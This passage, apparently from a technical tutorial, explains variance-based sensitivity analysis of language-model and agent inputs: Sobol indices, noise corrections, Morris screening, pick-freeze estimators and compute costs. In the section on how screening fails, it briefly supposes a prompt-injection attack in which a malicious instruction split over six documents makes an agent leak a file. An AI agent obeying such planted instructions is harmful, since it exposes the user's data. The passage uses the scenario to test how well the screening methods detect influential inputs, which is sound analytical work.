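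For an agent, the kernel k could be 1 if two runs call the same tools in the same order and 0 otherwise. If unrelated runs match 40% of the time and runs with the same user instruction match 70% of the time, the instruction's index is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. This kernel would not detect a change in a tool call's recipient, so the analyst has to decide which differences count.

A related family of indices uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which measures statistical dependence between an input and the output. *Kernel-based sensitivity analysis for (excursion) sets* (2023) extends it to outputs that are sets, and notes that it works for any output space with a suitable bounded kernel. But dividing this measure into shares also requires a special kernel for each input. The indices based on the maximum mean discrepancy need a kernel only for the output, which is simpler when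 the inputs are photographs and web pages.

### How random variation biases the indices

*Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* (Kouye and Mazo, 2022) models a system whose output varies between runs on the same input as Y = f(X, Z), where X is the input and Z is the randomness of the run. Let Q(X) be the average of Y over many runs on the same input. The variance of Y is then V + s², where V, the systematic variance, is the variance of Q(X) across inputs, and s², the noise, is the average variance between runs on the same input.

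*A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) gives the usual estimator of the total index, which has the same form as the swap index in the previous section. The estimator is the average squared difference between the scores of two runs whose inputs differ only in channel i, divided by twice the variance.

Suppose the model ignores channel i. Both runs then have the same average score Q, and their actual scores are Q + e1 and Q + e2, where e1 and e2 are independent random errors with mean zero. The difference is e1 − e2. Its average square is s² + s² = 2s², because the cross term averages to zero. Dividing by 2(V + s²) gives

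estimated Ti = s² / (V + s²)

If V = 0.06 and s² = 0.04, the estimate is 0.4. An analyst would conclude that a channel the model ignores is involved in 40% of the variance. Adding more inputs doesn't help, because the estimate converges to 0.4.

For a channel with a true total index of Ti, the estimate is (V·Ti + s²) / (V + s²). With the same numbers, a true index of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.7.

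The numerator of the first-order index doesn't have this bias. It is the covariance between two runs that share channel i and differ in everything else, including their random errors. Independent errors add nothing to a covariance, so the numerator is still V·Si, and a channel with no influence correctly gets zero. But the denominator still includes the noise variance, so a true first-order index of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3. *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output* (Kotlyarov and Prikhodko, 2018) states that noise inflates both indices, but its correction formula implies that noise shrinks the first-order one.

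Noise can therefore look like interaction. If a channel acts entirely on its own and both its indices are 0.5, the noisy estimates are 0.3 and 0.7. A gap of 0.4 would normally mean the channel interacts strongly with others.

In the chair example, suppose the analyst sees only one sampled "yes" or "no" per input and scores it 1 or 0. The noise variance for each input is p(1 − p), which averages 0.11375 over the four combinations. By coincidence, this equals the systematic variance, so every ignored channel gets a total index of 0.5. The question's total index rises from 0.335 to 0.668, while its first-order index falls from 0.198 to 0.099.

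### Removing the noise

The most direct remedy is to run the model m times on each input and average the scores, which reduces the noise variance to s²/m. In the example with V = 0.06 and s² = 0.04, the false index falls from 0.4 to 0.14 with four runs per input and to 0.06 with ten.

Repeated runs use up calls that could have gone to new inputs. Kouye and Mazo cite a result for simpler estimators that the number of inputs should grow as the two-thirds power of the budget and the number of runs per input as the one-third power. For 1,000 calls, that suggests roughly 100 inputs with ten runs each. Sobol indices don't meet the conditions for this result because they are ratios that become unstable when the estimated variance is close to zero. Kouye and Mazo therefore modify the estimator and choose the split between inputs and runs according to how noisy the model is.

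The best split also depends on the purpose. When Messing estimated average accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark, using two thirds of the calls for reruns made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as with a better split. Adding questions reduces the noise in an average, but it doesn't reduce the bias in a total index.

A cheaper remedy is to measure the noise and subtract it. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko add a dummy input that the model can't depend on, so that changing it is the same as running the model again. Its estimated total index, Tt, measures the noise. The corrected indices are

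Ti = (estimated Ti − Tt) / (1 − Tt) and Si = estimated Si / (1 − Tt)

With Tt = 0.4, the formulas correct the noisy estimates of 0.7 and 0.3 both to 0.5. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko derive the formulas for noise that does not depend on the inputs. Sampled answers don't meet that condition, because they vary more when the model is less certain. But the derivation above uses only the average noise, so the formulas still recover the indices of the average score if the errors are independent between runs. In the chair example, where the noise ranges from 0.0475 to 0.2275, they correct 0.668 to 0.335. In Kotlyarov and Prikhodko's tests, the corrected estimates were much less biased but varied more. If Tt is 0.9, dividing by 1 − Tt makes any error ten times as large.

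The third remedy is to use the same random numbers in both runs. A model can choose each token by adding random noise to every token's log-probability and picking the token with the largest sum, a procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records this noise and reuses it after changing the input. If the change doesn't affect the token probabilities, the two outputs are identical and the estimated total index is exactly zero. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) similarly uses shared noise to compare two models.

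For channels that do matter, however, sharing noise changes what the index measures. The noise becomes one more input, so each channel's total index includes that channel's interactions with the noise, and the denominator still includes the noise. In the chair example, the image's total index would be 0.604 instead of 0.802.

Shared noise also works less well for long texts. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) proves that two draws with the same Gumbel noise agree with probability at least (1 − D) / (1 + D), where D is the total variation distance between the two distributions. No method can make them agree with probability above 1 − D. If D is 0.05 at every token, even the best token-by-token matching keeps two texts identical for 50 tokens only about 8% of the time, and after the first difference the model is continuing two different texts.

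Many commercial providers don't let users fix the random seed, and setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the likeliest token, doesn't reliably make outputs repeatable. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 and found that scores varied about as much between runs at zero as at 0.7. It suggests that how providers batch requests may be one cause. Even if zero temperature did make the output repeatable, it would reduce each probability to a single answer, as in the third row of the table at the start of this section.

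Scoring the model's output probabilities instead of sampled answers avoids sampling noise. For the chair question, the probability of "yes" gives V without s², so one call per input is enough. This works best for short answers. If a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning it sampled, so the analyst still needs several runs per input.

### How much variance comes from prompts, models and reruns

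Haase and colleagues measured the noise in a creative task by asking 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and ran each model 100 times on each prompt, for 12,000 responses. They scored each response on originality, the average grade of its ideas on a scale from 1 to 5, and on fluency, the number of ideas.

| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
| --- | --- | --- |
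| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model and prompt combined (interaction) | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Reruns of the same model and prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |

With one run per prompt, the usual estimator would therefore give a factor with no influence a total index of about 0.11 for originality and 0.34 for fluency. The index is lower for originality partly because that score averages over all the ideas in a response, sometimes more than 150, which reduces noise, while fluency is a single count.

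The prompt's share also depends on which prompts the experiment included. Five of the ten used a deliberate strategy, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person. Four others made minor changes to the basic prompt, such as rewording the request or adding typos, and their outputs scored about the same as the basic prompt's. If the experiment had included only minor changes, prompts would probably have explained a much smaller share of the variance in originality.

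*Brittlebench* tested minor changes to benchmark questions. Changes that kept the meaning accounted for about half of the variance in correctness in most open-weight models, and for more than 25% in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Brittlebench* computes the variance across wordings for each question and then averages it, so its measure is a total index for wording. Each wording was run only once, so the measure also includes all of the noise derived above, and the paper treats its figures as upper bounds. Reruns would be needed to tell how much of the measured variance is due to wording.

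Potatmitis and colleagues tested ten reasoning strategies, such as searching through a tree of partial solutions, on one small model, and separately tested 12 models with a single simple prompt. They ran each configuration 30 times on each of six tasks. They attribute only 1.2% of the variance to repeat effects in the strategy comparison and 0.6% in the model comparison, but these figures cover only shifts that affect a whole run. If a model gets one question right in the first run and wrong in the second, and does the reverse on another question, its average is the same in both runs. Such reversals count as unexplained variance, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. Since the analysis had already accounted for each system's average on each question, most of the unexplained variance is probably variation between reruns.

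None of the factors in these three studies is an input channel in the full sense. Changing the model replaces the function f, and rerunning the model changes only the randomness Z. Paraphrasing changes a channel's wording but not its content, as noted under replacement rules.

A benchmark item comes closest to being an input channel, but it combines several channels with a correct answer. If items explain most of the variance in correctness, some items are consistently harder than others, but this doesn't show whether the model relied on the picture or the text. To find out, the analyst would have to split each item into its picture and its question and recombine them across items. Many of the new pairs would have no correct answer, so the analyst would have to score a fixed answer instead.

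## Screening many channels with the Morris method

An agent's input may have 40 channels, for example 20 web documents, ten tool results and ten memory entries. If each can be kept or replaced, there are 2^40 combinations, about a trillion. Estimating precise Sobol indices for all 40 would take more runs than most analysts can do, and many of those runs would measure channels that hardly matter. Screening first uses relatively few runs to identify those channels, so that the analyst can hold them constant and study the rest properly.

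Screening relies on the assumption that only a few channels matter. Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, call this factor sparsity and warn that a small screen may miss important inputs when it doesn't hold. The assumption is plausible for search results, since often only one or two documents bear on the question, but less so for a list of instructions that each govern part of the answer. When in doubt, it is better to keep a channel, because keeping an irrelevant one wastes some later runs, but nobody looks again at an important one that the screen dropped.

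### The algorithm

The usual screening method is the one Morris proposed in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. With on/off channels it works like this:

1. Set each channel to on or off at random, with equal probability, and run the model.
2. Pick a channel at random, switch it, and run the model again. The score with the channel on minus the score with it off is an elementary effect of that channel.
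3. Leave that channel in its new state and switch another one. Continue until every channel has changed once.
4. Start again from a new random setting, until there are r such sequences, called trajectories.

A trajectory through d channels takes d + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per channel, so a screen with r trajectories takes r(d + 1) runs. For 40 channels and ten trajectories, that is 410 runs. Measuring the same 400 effects with separate pairs of runs would take 800. Trajectories save almost half the runs because most runs are both the end of one step and the start of the next.

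The random starting points matter because a single baseline can mislead. The lecture slides *Experimental Design for Simulation* give the example of a game of capture the flag, in which changing speed alone and stealth alone suggests that neither is important, because the two matter in combination. (Leave-one-out has the same weakness, since it measures one elementary effect per channel, always from the full input.)

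Recommendations for r vary. Morris used three or four trajectories, and Iooss and Lemaître cite a range of 4 to 10. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) gives 10 to 50 as typical. The paper also suggests generating 500 to 1,000 candidate trajectories and running only the ten or so that lie furthest apart, which requires no extra model calls.

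### Reading the elementary effects

Let D be the elementary effect of a channel, which varies with the settings of the other channels. The method reports three statistics:

μ = mean of D

μ* = mean of |D|

σ = standard deviation of D

The mean, μ, gives the direction of the effect and its average size, but positive and negative effects cancel. In the earlier cat example, adding a cat to the picture raises the probability of "yes" by 1 for one question and lowers it by 1 for the other, so the picture's μ is 0 but its μ* is 1. Campolongo and her co-authors introduced μ* to avoid missing inputs like this. Comparing μ* with μ also recovers information about direction that μ* alone loses, because μ* equals the absolute value of μ when all the effects have the same sign and exceeds it otherwise.

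The standard deviation, σ, shows how much the channel's effect depends on the circumstances. For a numerical input, such as the flow rate of a river, a large σ can mean either that the input interacts with others or that its own effect is curved. Woods and Lewis point out that the statistics can't separate the two. An on/off channel has only two values, so its effect can't be curved, and σ measures only interaction.

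But it also picks up noise. If s² is again the variance between reruns, the noise adds 2s² to the variance of the effects. A channel that has no effect on the output then has a μ* of about 1.13s if the noise is roughly normal, or 0.23 with the previous section's s² of 0.04. The dummy input from that section helps here too, because the analyst can keep any real channel that clearly scores higher than the dummy.

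### What counts as a step

Morris designed the method for numerical inputs. The analyst scales each input to run from 0 to 1, restricts it to p equally spaced levels, moves it by a step Δ and divides the change in the output by Δ. The usual choice is Δ = p / (2(p − 1)), which is 2/3 for four levels and 1 for two. The two-level case is the on/off design.

Text has no such scale. *Modular Conversational Agents for Surveys and Interviews* (2024) points out that some changes to a prompt aren't feasible and that derivatives may not exist. In an on/off design, the step is the replacement itself, so the change in output isn't divided by a step size. But the ranking then depends on how drastic each replacement is. A screen that swaps whole documents and only paraphrases the user's instruction will probably rank the instruction low, however much the model relies on it. Documents are easy to compare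 with one another because the same replacement rule can apply to all of them. A blanked photograph and a deleted sentence are not obviously steps of the same size, so I would not read much into their relative rank.

Steps can also be too small. *PARQO* (2024) uses the Morris method to study how databases plan their queries. It warns that the method may miss critical features, and makes this less likely by using a large enough step and enough starting points. For a search result, a large step would mean changing the fact the question is about.

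Some channels have more than two values. Four levels of blur in a photograph have a natural order, but σ may be large only because a chair in it becomes unrecognisable at the third level. Five alternative search results have no order, so calling one "higher" than another would be arbitrary. μ is therefore meaningless for that channel, and only μ* or the mean squared change is informative.

### The link to Sobol indices

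Morris statistics are in the units of the output score and don't sum to one. A μ* of 0.3 means that switching the channel moves the score by 0.3 on average. The statistics convert exactly into Sobol indices when the channels are independent, on/off, and each on half the time.

Hold all the other channels fixed. Switching channel i moves the score between two values that are D apart and equally likely. Each lies D/2 from their midpoint, so their variance is D²/4. The total index is the average of this variance over the settings of the other channels, divided by the variance of the score, V. Since the mean of D² is μ² + σ²,

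Ti = (μ² + σ²) / (4V)

For the first-order index, average the score over the other channels first. The average with channel i on and the average with it off are μ apart, so their variance is μ²/4, and

Si = μ² / (4V)

The difference between the two indices, σ²/(4V), is the share of the variance that comes from interactions involving channel i. With few trajectories, the estimate of Si tends to be slightly high, because the square of an estimated mean exceeds the square of the true mean by σ²/r on average.

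Theoretical computer scientists call the same quantity "influence". *A robust Khintchine inequality, and algorithms for computing optimal constants* (2012) defines the influence of an on/off variable as the average variance that remains when all the other variables are fixed, which is the numerator of the total index. *Gowers Uniformity, Influence of Variables, and PCPs* equates influence with a quarter of the mean squared change, for functions that take only the values −1 and 1.

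No such identity holds for μ*. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) notes that μ* can rank inputs much as the total index does, but that nobody had formally proved a link between the two. The rankings can differ even for on/off channels. Suppose one document always changes the score by 1, and another changes it by 3 in a quarter of the settings and by 0 in the rest. The first has the higher μ* (1 against 0.75), but the second has a total index 2.25 times as large. Campolongo and her co-authors preferred absolute values because they are more robust than squares. For on/off channels I would also report the mean square, since it needs no extra runs.

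The identity also helps us decide what counts as a large σ. *Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows* (2025) treats an input as almost linear if σ/μ* is at most 0.1. Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, flagged inputs only at ratios of 0.6 or more. If a channel's effects all have the same sign, interactions make up 1% of its total index when the ratio is 0.1 and 26% when it is 0.6.

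The results above assume that each channel is on half the time. If channel i is on with probability p, the 1/4 in both formulas becomes p(1 − p), and the effects must be averaged over the other channels at their real frequencies. An agent seldom works with half its documents missing, and a document may well matter more when fewer others compete with it.

### A three-channel example

Take an agent with a user's instruction (U), a tool result (T) and a memory entry (M), each 1 when on and 0 when off. The invented score is

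Y = U + 2T + 2UT + 0M

The memory entry does nothing, so four combinations are enough to describe the score:

| | Tool result off | Tool result on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction off | 0 | 2 |
| Instruction on | 1 | 5 |

The mean is 2 and the variance is (4 + 0 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3.5, so 4V is 14. The instruction adds 1 without the tool result and 3 with it. The tool result adds 2 without the instruction and 4 with it.

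| Channel | μ | σ | First-order index | Total index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | 2 | 1 | 4/14 = 0.286 | 5/14 = 0.357 |
| Tool result | 3 | 1 | 9/14 = 0.643 | 10/14 = 0.714 |
| Memory entry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two nonzero standard deviations show the interaction, which accounts for 1/14 (0.071) of the variance. The ratios of σ to μ* are 0.5 and 0.33, so the stricter threshold above would flag both channels and the looser one would flag neither.

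A real screen measures only some of these effects. Suppose the first trajectory starts with only the tool result on, at a score of 2. Switching on the memory entry leaves the score at 2, switching on the instruction raises it to 5, and switching off the tool result lowers it to 1. The effects are 0 for the memory entry, 3 for the instruction and 4 for the tool result. The second trajectory starts with only the memory entry on, at a score of 0. Switching on the tool result raises the score to 2, switching on the instruction raises it to 5, and switching off the memory entry leaves it at 5.

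In both trajectories the instruction's effect was 3. Its estimated μ is therefore 3 instead of 2, and its estimated σ is 0, as if it didn't interact with anything. This happens by chance in half of all screens with two trajectories, but in only one in 512 with ten. (Two trajectories through three channels also take eight runs, enough to try every combination, so nobody should screen an input this small.)

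### Screening groups of channels

When r(d + 1) runs are too many, the analyst can switch several channels together as a group. With ten trajectories, screening 40 channels in eight groups of five takes 90 runs. If two groups matter, screening their ten channels individually takes another 110 runs, for a total of 200 instead of the 410 needed to screen all 40 channels individually. Woods and Lewis trace the idea to pooled blood tests, in which a laboratory tests a mixture of samples and then tests the individual samples only if the mixture is positive.

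Sequential bifurcation compares a run with every channel on to a run with every channel off. If the scores differ, it splits the channels in half, finds which half is responsible and splits again. If exactly one of 64 documents matters and the model has no noise, the method finds that document in eight runs. But it assumes that all channels push the score in the same direction. If one document supports "yes" and another supports "no" equally strongly, removing both may leave the answer unchanged, and the method then discards both.

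The group version of the Morris method partly avoids this cancellation. Each member of a group starts in its own random state and then switches, so some documents appear while others disappear, and opposing documents no longer always cancel. The group's score must be μ*, because the change has no single direction. Campolongo and colleagues tested this on nine inputs in three groups. When each group mixed important and unimportant inputs, the method got the order of the groups slightly wrong but correctly scored them as similarly important.

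Switching every member of a group can still hide an interaction between them. If the picture and the question from the cat example form one group, switching both turns a cat with "Is there a cat?" into no cat with "Is the picture free of cats?", and the answer is "yes" both times. The answer also stays the same from every other starting point, so the group scores zero even though it alone determines the answer. Drawing a new random state for each member, instead of always switching it, solves the problem because the answer then changes half the time.

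### How well screening works and how it fails

The Morris method has a good record on simulators. Campolongo and her co-authors used it to screen 56 inputs of an atmospheric chemistry model with 570 runs, then checked the result with a variance-based analysis. The 14 inputs ranked lowest by the screening accounted for less than 1% of the variance in each of the five outputs.

Woods and Lewis compared six screening methods on two test functions with 20 inputs each, and judged the elementary effects method the most effective and robust. In the function with ten strong inputs, the method found eight of them with two trajectories (42 runs) and all ten with four trajectories. The other function had six active inputs, several of them weak. The method found three of these with two trajectories and five with four trajectories, but still missed the sixth with ten trajectories. It did not wrongly flag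 any inactive inputs in these screens.

Effects that depend on rare combinations of channels are harder to detect. Suppose an attacker splits a malicious instruction over six documents, and the agent leaks a file only if all six are present. Each document then has an effect only when the other five are present, which is one of their 32 possible settings. The chance of observing no effect from a given document is 73% with ten trajectories and still 20% with 50. Yet if the score is 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, each document's total index is 0.51.

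Keeping each document on 90% of the time would make the other five present together in 59% of settings. A radial design allows this because it makes each change from the same starting point, whereas an ordinary trajectory switches every channel and so ends with most of them off. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011) also found radial designs better than trajectories for elementary effects. With a radial design, the analyst can begin with a small screen and add runs until there are enough to estimate total indices.

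Duplicated information, as in the earlier example of two sentences that state one fact, causes the opposite difficulty. If ten documents state the same fact, each one matters only when the other nine are off, which is one of the 512 possible on/off settings of those nine. Keeping more documents on makes that setting even rarer. The analyst should put the ten in one group and switch them on or off together.

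Some designs are also meant for strong interactions. Saltelli (2007), in *Screening active inputs in factor-rich models*, adds steps that change every input except one. His design needs 36 runs for 15 inputs, compared with 160 for ten trajectories, but a single pass gives only two elementary effects per input. Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni (2009), in *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties*, report that with a large enough sample the same runs also give accurate variance-based indices.

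Discarding runs can hide a channel's influence too. Nanini and colleagues screened seven inputs of Pulse, a simulator of human physiology, in eight combinations of illness severity and sex. They kept an elementary effect only if both of its runs passed their quality checks. In three combinations, this filter removed every elementary effect of the inspired oxygen level. With a looser filter, the same input had the largest influence on blood oxygen. Discarding an agent's refusals, timeouts and malformed tool calls could hide a channel in the same way. If one document makes the agent refuse and the analyst drops refusals as missing data, the screen loses the runs that show the document's effect. Giving refusals their own score is safer.

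### Uses on neural networks

Few Morris screens of neural networks have been published, and even fewer of a language model's input channels. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia and de França, 2024) included the method in a benchmark of explanation techniques for regression models, one of them a small neural network, on data from 100 physics equations. Two other techniques, Partial Effects and SHAP, were the most robust. *Analysis of three dimensional potential problems in non-homogeneous media* (2020) and *Stochastic analysis of heterogeneous porous material* (2020) apply the Morris method to parameters in work with physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy physical equations. Both papers rank parameters by the square root of σ² + μ*². For on/off channels, this overstates any channel whose effects change sign. In the cat example, it would raise the picture's mean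 square from 1 to 2.

The closest work on language models uses a grid instead of Morris screening. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh used six models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They combined choices such as persona, framing and temperature into 2,592 cells across the models, then divided the variance in the answers among those choices. A grid is practical for a handful of choices, but not for 40 documents and tool results. The evidence that Morris screening finds the right inputs comes mostly from simulators and test functions, where rerunning the same input usually gives the same output.

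## Estimating Sobol indices and counting model calls

Once screening has left a handful of channels, the analyst can measure how much of the variance each one accounts for. To estimate the first-order index of the photograph directly, the analyst fixes one photograph, runs the model with many random questions and documents, averages the scores, and repeats this with other photographs. The variance of these averages is the numerator of the index. But 500 photographs with 500 random settings of the other channels each take 250,000 runs, and doing this for four channels takes a million. Pick-freeze sampling needs only 3,000 runs for four channels, because it compares pairs of runs that have the same inputs in some channels and different inputs in others.

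### Two matrices and their hybrids

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw N complete inputs from the reference distribution. They form matrix A, with one row per input and one column per channel.
2. Draw another N inputs independently to form matrix B.
3. For each channel i, copy A and replace column i with column i of B. This gives a hybrid matrix, Ci.
4. Run the model on every row of every matrix.

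A, B and the d hybrids have N rows each, so the design takes N(d + 2) runs. Let a, b and c be the scores on the same row of A, B and Ci, and let V be the variance of the score. The formulas that M. J. W. Jansen published in 1999 are

Ti = mean of (a − c)² / (2V)

Si = 1 − mean of (b − c)² / (2V)

where the means are over the N rows. The formula for Ti is the total-index estimator from the discussion of noise. The formula for Si relies on the fact that half the mean squared difference between two scores with variance V equals V minus their covariance. The inputs that produce b and c share only channel i, so their covariance is the variance due to channel i alone.

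In the chair example, suppose a row of A has a picture with a chair and a neutral question, which scores 0.90. The same row of B has a picture without a chair and a leading question, which scores 0.65. The image's hybrid combines B's picture with A's question and scores 0.10, so this row adds (0.90 − 0.10)² / 2 = 0.32 to the average for the image's total index. Half of the rows add nothing because their A and B versions have the same kind of picture. Over many rows the average approaches 0.09125, which is 0.802 of the variance, as before.

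Many other formulas use the same runs. The R package *sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021) offers four for the first-order index and eight for the total index. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* uses Jansen's formulas because they tend to be more stable and less variable, particularly for strongly nonlinear models.

*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for Jansen's total-index formula. It compares eight formulas on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs, varying the number of runs and the input distributions. For Jansen's formula and three others, the estimated ranking of the inputs had a median correlation of about 0.9 with the true ranking, compared with only 0.2 to 0.35 for the remaining four. The "true" indices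 were themselves large-sample estimates from Jansen's formula, which may have favoured it slightly, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

No formula for estimating first-order indices is best in every case. In *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026), a pick-freeze estimator did best for indices of 0.31 and 0.44 but was one of the two worst for small indices.

### Sampling error

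Estimates from a few hundred rows can be imprecise. For the chair example with N = 500 and random sampling, the 95% interval is about 0.80 ± 0.10 for the image's total index and 0.20 ± 0.10 for the question's first-order index, even if the analyst already knows the variance. The *sensobol* package's demonstration uses a standard test function with eight inputs and 1,024 rows, or 10,240 runs. The interval for the largest first-order index is 0.58 to 0.85, and the true value is 0.716. Random error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving an interval takes four times as many runs.

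Low-discrepancy sampling can reduce the error without more runs because it spreads points more evenly than random sampling, which leaves clusters and gaps. The analyst generates N points, each with 2d coordinates between 0 and 1, uses the first d coordinates for A and the rest for B, and converts each coordinate into a channel's content. With 200 photographs, for example, a coordinate of 0.37 selects the 75th.

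In the 2020 benchmark, seven of the eight formulas estimated the true indices more accurately with these sequences than with random numbers. *sensobol* notes that random numbers may do better when high-order interactions are important. The gains may also be smaller when photographs or documents are picked from a numbered list, because the list has no natural order and neighbouring points can produce very different scores. The sequence still makes each photograph appear about equally often. These sequences are best balanced when N is a power of two, so 512 rows are better than 500.

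The analyst can then estimate the remaining error by bootstrapping, which means drawing N row numbers with replacement, keeping each row's scores from A, B and all the hybrids together, and recalculating the indices. Repeating this 1,000 times requires no further model calls, and the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each index. But if 512 rows reuse only 40 photographs, this interval understates the uncertainty about photographs in general, because resampling rows counts repeated photographs as new ones. In that case, the analyst should resample the photographs as well.

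### Exact indices for a few on/off channels

Random sampling is wasteful when the analysis concerns one case and each channel is either present or replaced. Four such channels have only 16 combinations, so a design with 3,000 runs would repeat each one almost 190 times on average. If a combination gets the same score every time it is run, running each combination once gives the exact indices.

Let xi be 1 when channel i is present and −1 when it is replaced. Any score that depends on d on/off channels can then be written as a sum with one term for each set u of channels, including the empty set:

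f(x) = sum over u of wu × (the product of xi for the channels in u)

The coefficient wu is the average, over all 2^d combinations, of the score multiplied by that product. If each channel is present half the time, the products are uncorrelated, average to zero and always have a square of 1. The variance is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the empty set, whose coefficient is the mean. This gives

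Si = w{i}² / V

Ti = (sum of wu² over every set u that contains i) / V

The Walsh–Hadamard transform calculates all the coefficients by working through the channels one at a time. For each channel, it pairs the entries that differ only in that channel and replaces each pair with its sum and its difference, subtracting the entry where the channel is replaced from the entry where it is present. After the last channel, it divides the results by 2^d.

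Suppose a model has to say whether a room contains a chair, and receives a photograph, a caption and an object detector's report. The probabilities of "yes" are invented:

| Channels present | Score | After detector step | After caption step | After image step | Coefficient | Share of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2.40 | 5.90 | 0.7375 | (mean) |
| Detector | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.105 |
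| Caption | 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.0875 | 0.205 |
| Caption, detector | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.0375 | 0.038 |
| Image | 0.80 | 1.70 | 3.50 | 1.10 | 0.1375 | 0.506 |
| Image, detector | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.0375 | 0.038 |
| Image, caption | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.0625 | 0.105 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0125 | 0.004 |

The first-order indices are the single-channel shares in the table, 0.506 for the image, 0.205 for the caption and 0.105 for the detector. Each channel's total index is the sum of the shares of every set that contains it, which gives 0.653, 0.351 and 0.184, respectively.

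All three pairs have negative coefficients, which means that each source adds less when another is already present, as expected of sources that carry the same information. A positive coefficient would mean that the two channels reinforce each other. The indices don't show this difference because squaring the coefficients removes the sign, so it is worth reporting the coefficients too.

The transform assumes that each channel is present half the time. For other frequencies, the analyst can reweight the same eight scores, as in the chair example. If the scores come from sampled answers, the run-to-run variance s² adds s²/2^d to each squared coefficient on average, so the analyst still needs repeated runs.

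### Runs and tokens

The table compares costs for a prompt of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). These costs include only input tokens and apply when replacements are as long as the originals.

| Channels | Full on/off design, runs per case | Tokens per case | Pick-freeze runs, N = 500 | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 80,000 | 3,000 | 15 million |
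| 8 | 256 | 1.28 million | 5,000 | 25 million |
| 12 | 4,096 | 20.5 million | 7,000 | 35 million |
| 16 | 65,536 | 328 million | 9,000 | 45 million |

Each extra channel doubles the number of runs in the full design but adds only N runs to pick-freeze sampling. For a single case, the full design takes fewer runs than pick-freeze sampling for up to 12 channels. For a population, each row of A and B can contain a new photograph, question and document, so the 3,000 runs cover many cases. The same number of runs would be enough for full on/off designs on 187 cases with four channels, which would show how much the indices vary from case to case.

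Testing an agent can take far more model calls than the table shows. If a task takes ten model calls, 3,000 runs require 30,000 calls, and each call usually resends a growing conversation. To reduce the number of runs, the analyst can exchange several columns together and estimate one index for the group. For example, treating 20 documents as one channel requires 19 fewer hybrid matrices.

The analyst can avoid some repeated runs by caching every score and reusing it when the same input recurs. With on/off channels that are each present half the time, about half the hybrid rows are identical to rows of A, so caching saves many runs. It is safe only if the score is repeatable, because reusing a noisy score would hide some of the noise that the dummy-channel correction has to measure.

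Some model providers also store the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same text. If the prompt contains four on/off channels of equal length, one after another, the 16 prompts of the full design contain 64 channel-length blocks, but only 30 need new computation. With eight channels, 510 of 2,048 blocks need it. Pick-freeze sampling saves less computation, about a quarter of the blocks with four channels. Putting the least variable channels first would save more, but the new order may change how the model uses them.

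Batching, or processing many prompts together, saves time, and also money if the provider charges less for work that can wait, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens. Both designs are easy to batch because the analyst knows every input in advance. A live agent is harder to batch because its next prompt depends on the last tool result.

An analyst can use a cheaper model to test the code or choose N. Using it for the final indices is harder to justify, because they would describe a different function. Running both models on a few hundred shared inputs shows how large the error could be. If their scores correlate at 0.95, the cheaper model leaves 1 − 0.95², or 0.0975, of the expensive model's variance unexplained. A channel that the cheaper model ignores could therefore have a total index of almost 0.10 in the expensive one. An error of that size may be acceptable for identifying a channel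 with an index of 0.6, but not for ruling out a small dependence on untrusted web pages.

### Surrogates

A surrogate, or emulator, is a fast mathematical approximation fitted to a limited number of real runs. The analyst calculates the indices from the surrogate. The bound on a stand-in model's error applies here too, so a surrogate that explains 90% of the variance on new inputs could omit the effect of a channel with a total index of up to 0.10.

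Francom and Nachtsheim tested a surrogate on a model of material strength with ten parameters. Built from 1,000 runs, the surrogate matched the indices that the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test, which varies each input at its own frequency and looks for those frequencies in the output, obtained from two million runs. Pick-freeze sampling with nearly 1,000 runs gave fairly wide uncertainty. The surrogate was the most accurate option until tens of thousands of runs were available. But all ten inputs were numerical, and predicting the score between sampled points is much easier for numbers than for photographs or documents.

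Polynomial chaos is a surrogate that expresses the score as a weighted sum of polynomials. The polynomials are uncorrelated under the reference distribution, so the indices again come from squared coefficients. For on/off channels, this is the Walsh–Hadamard calculation. *Structured Neural Chaos* (Corona Guevara and Hu, 2026) gives the number of terms for d inputs and a maximum degree p as (d + p)! / (d! p!). At degree four, three inputs need 35 terms and eight need 495, so the number of runs needed to fit them also grows quickly. The paper's method replaces the fixed polynomials with neural networks and keeps only pairwise interactions.

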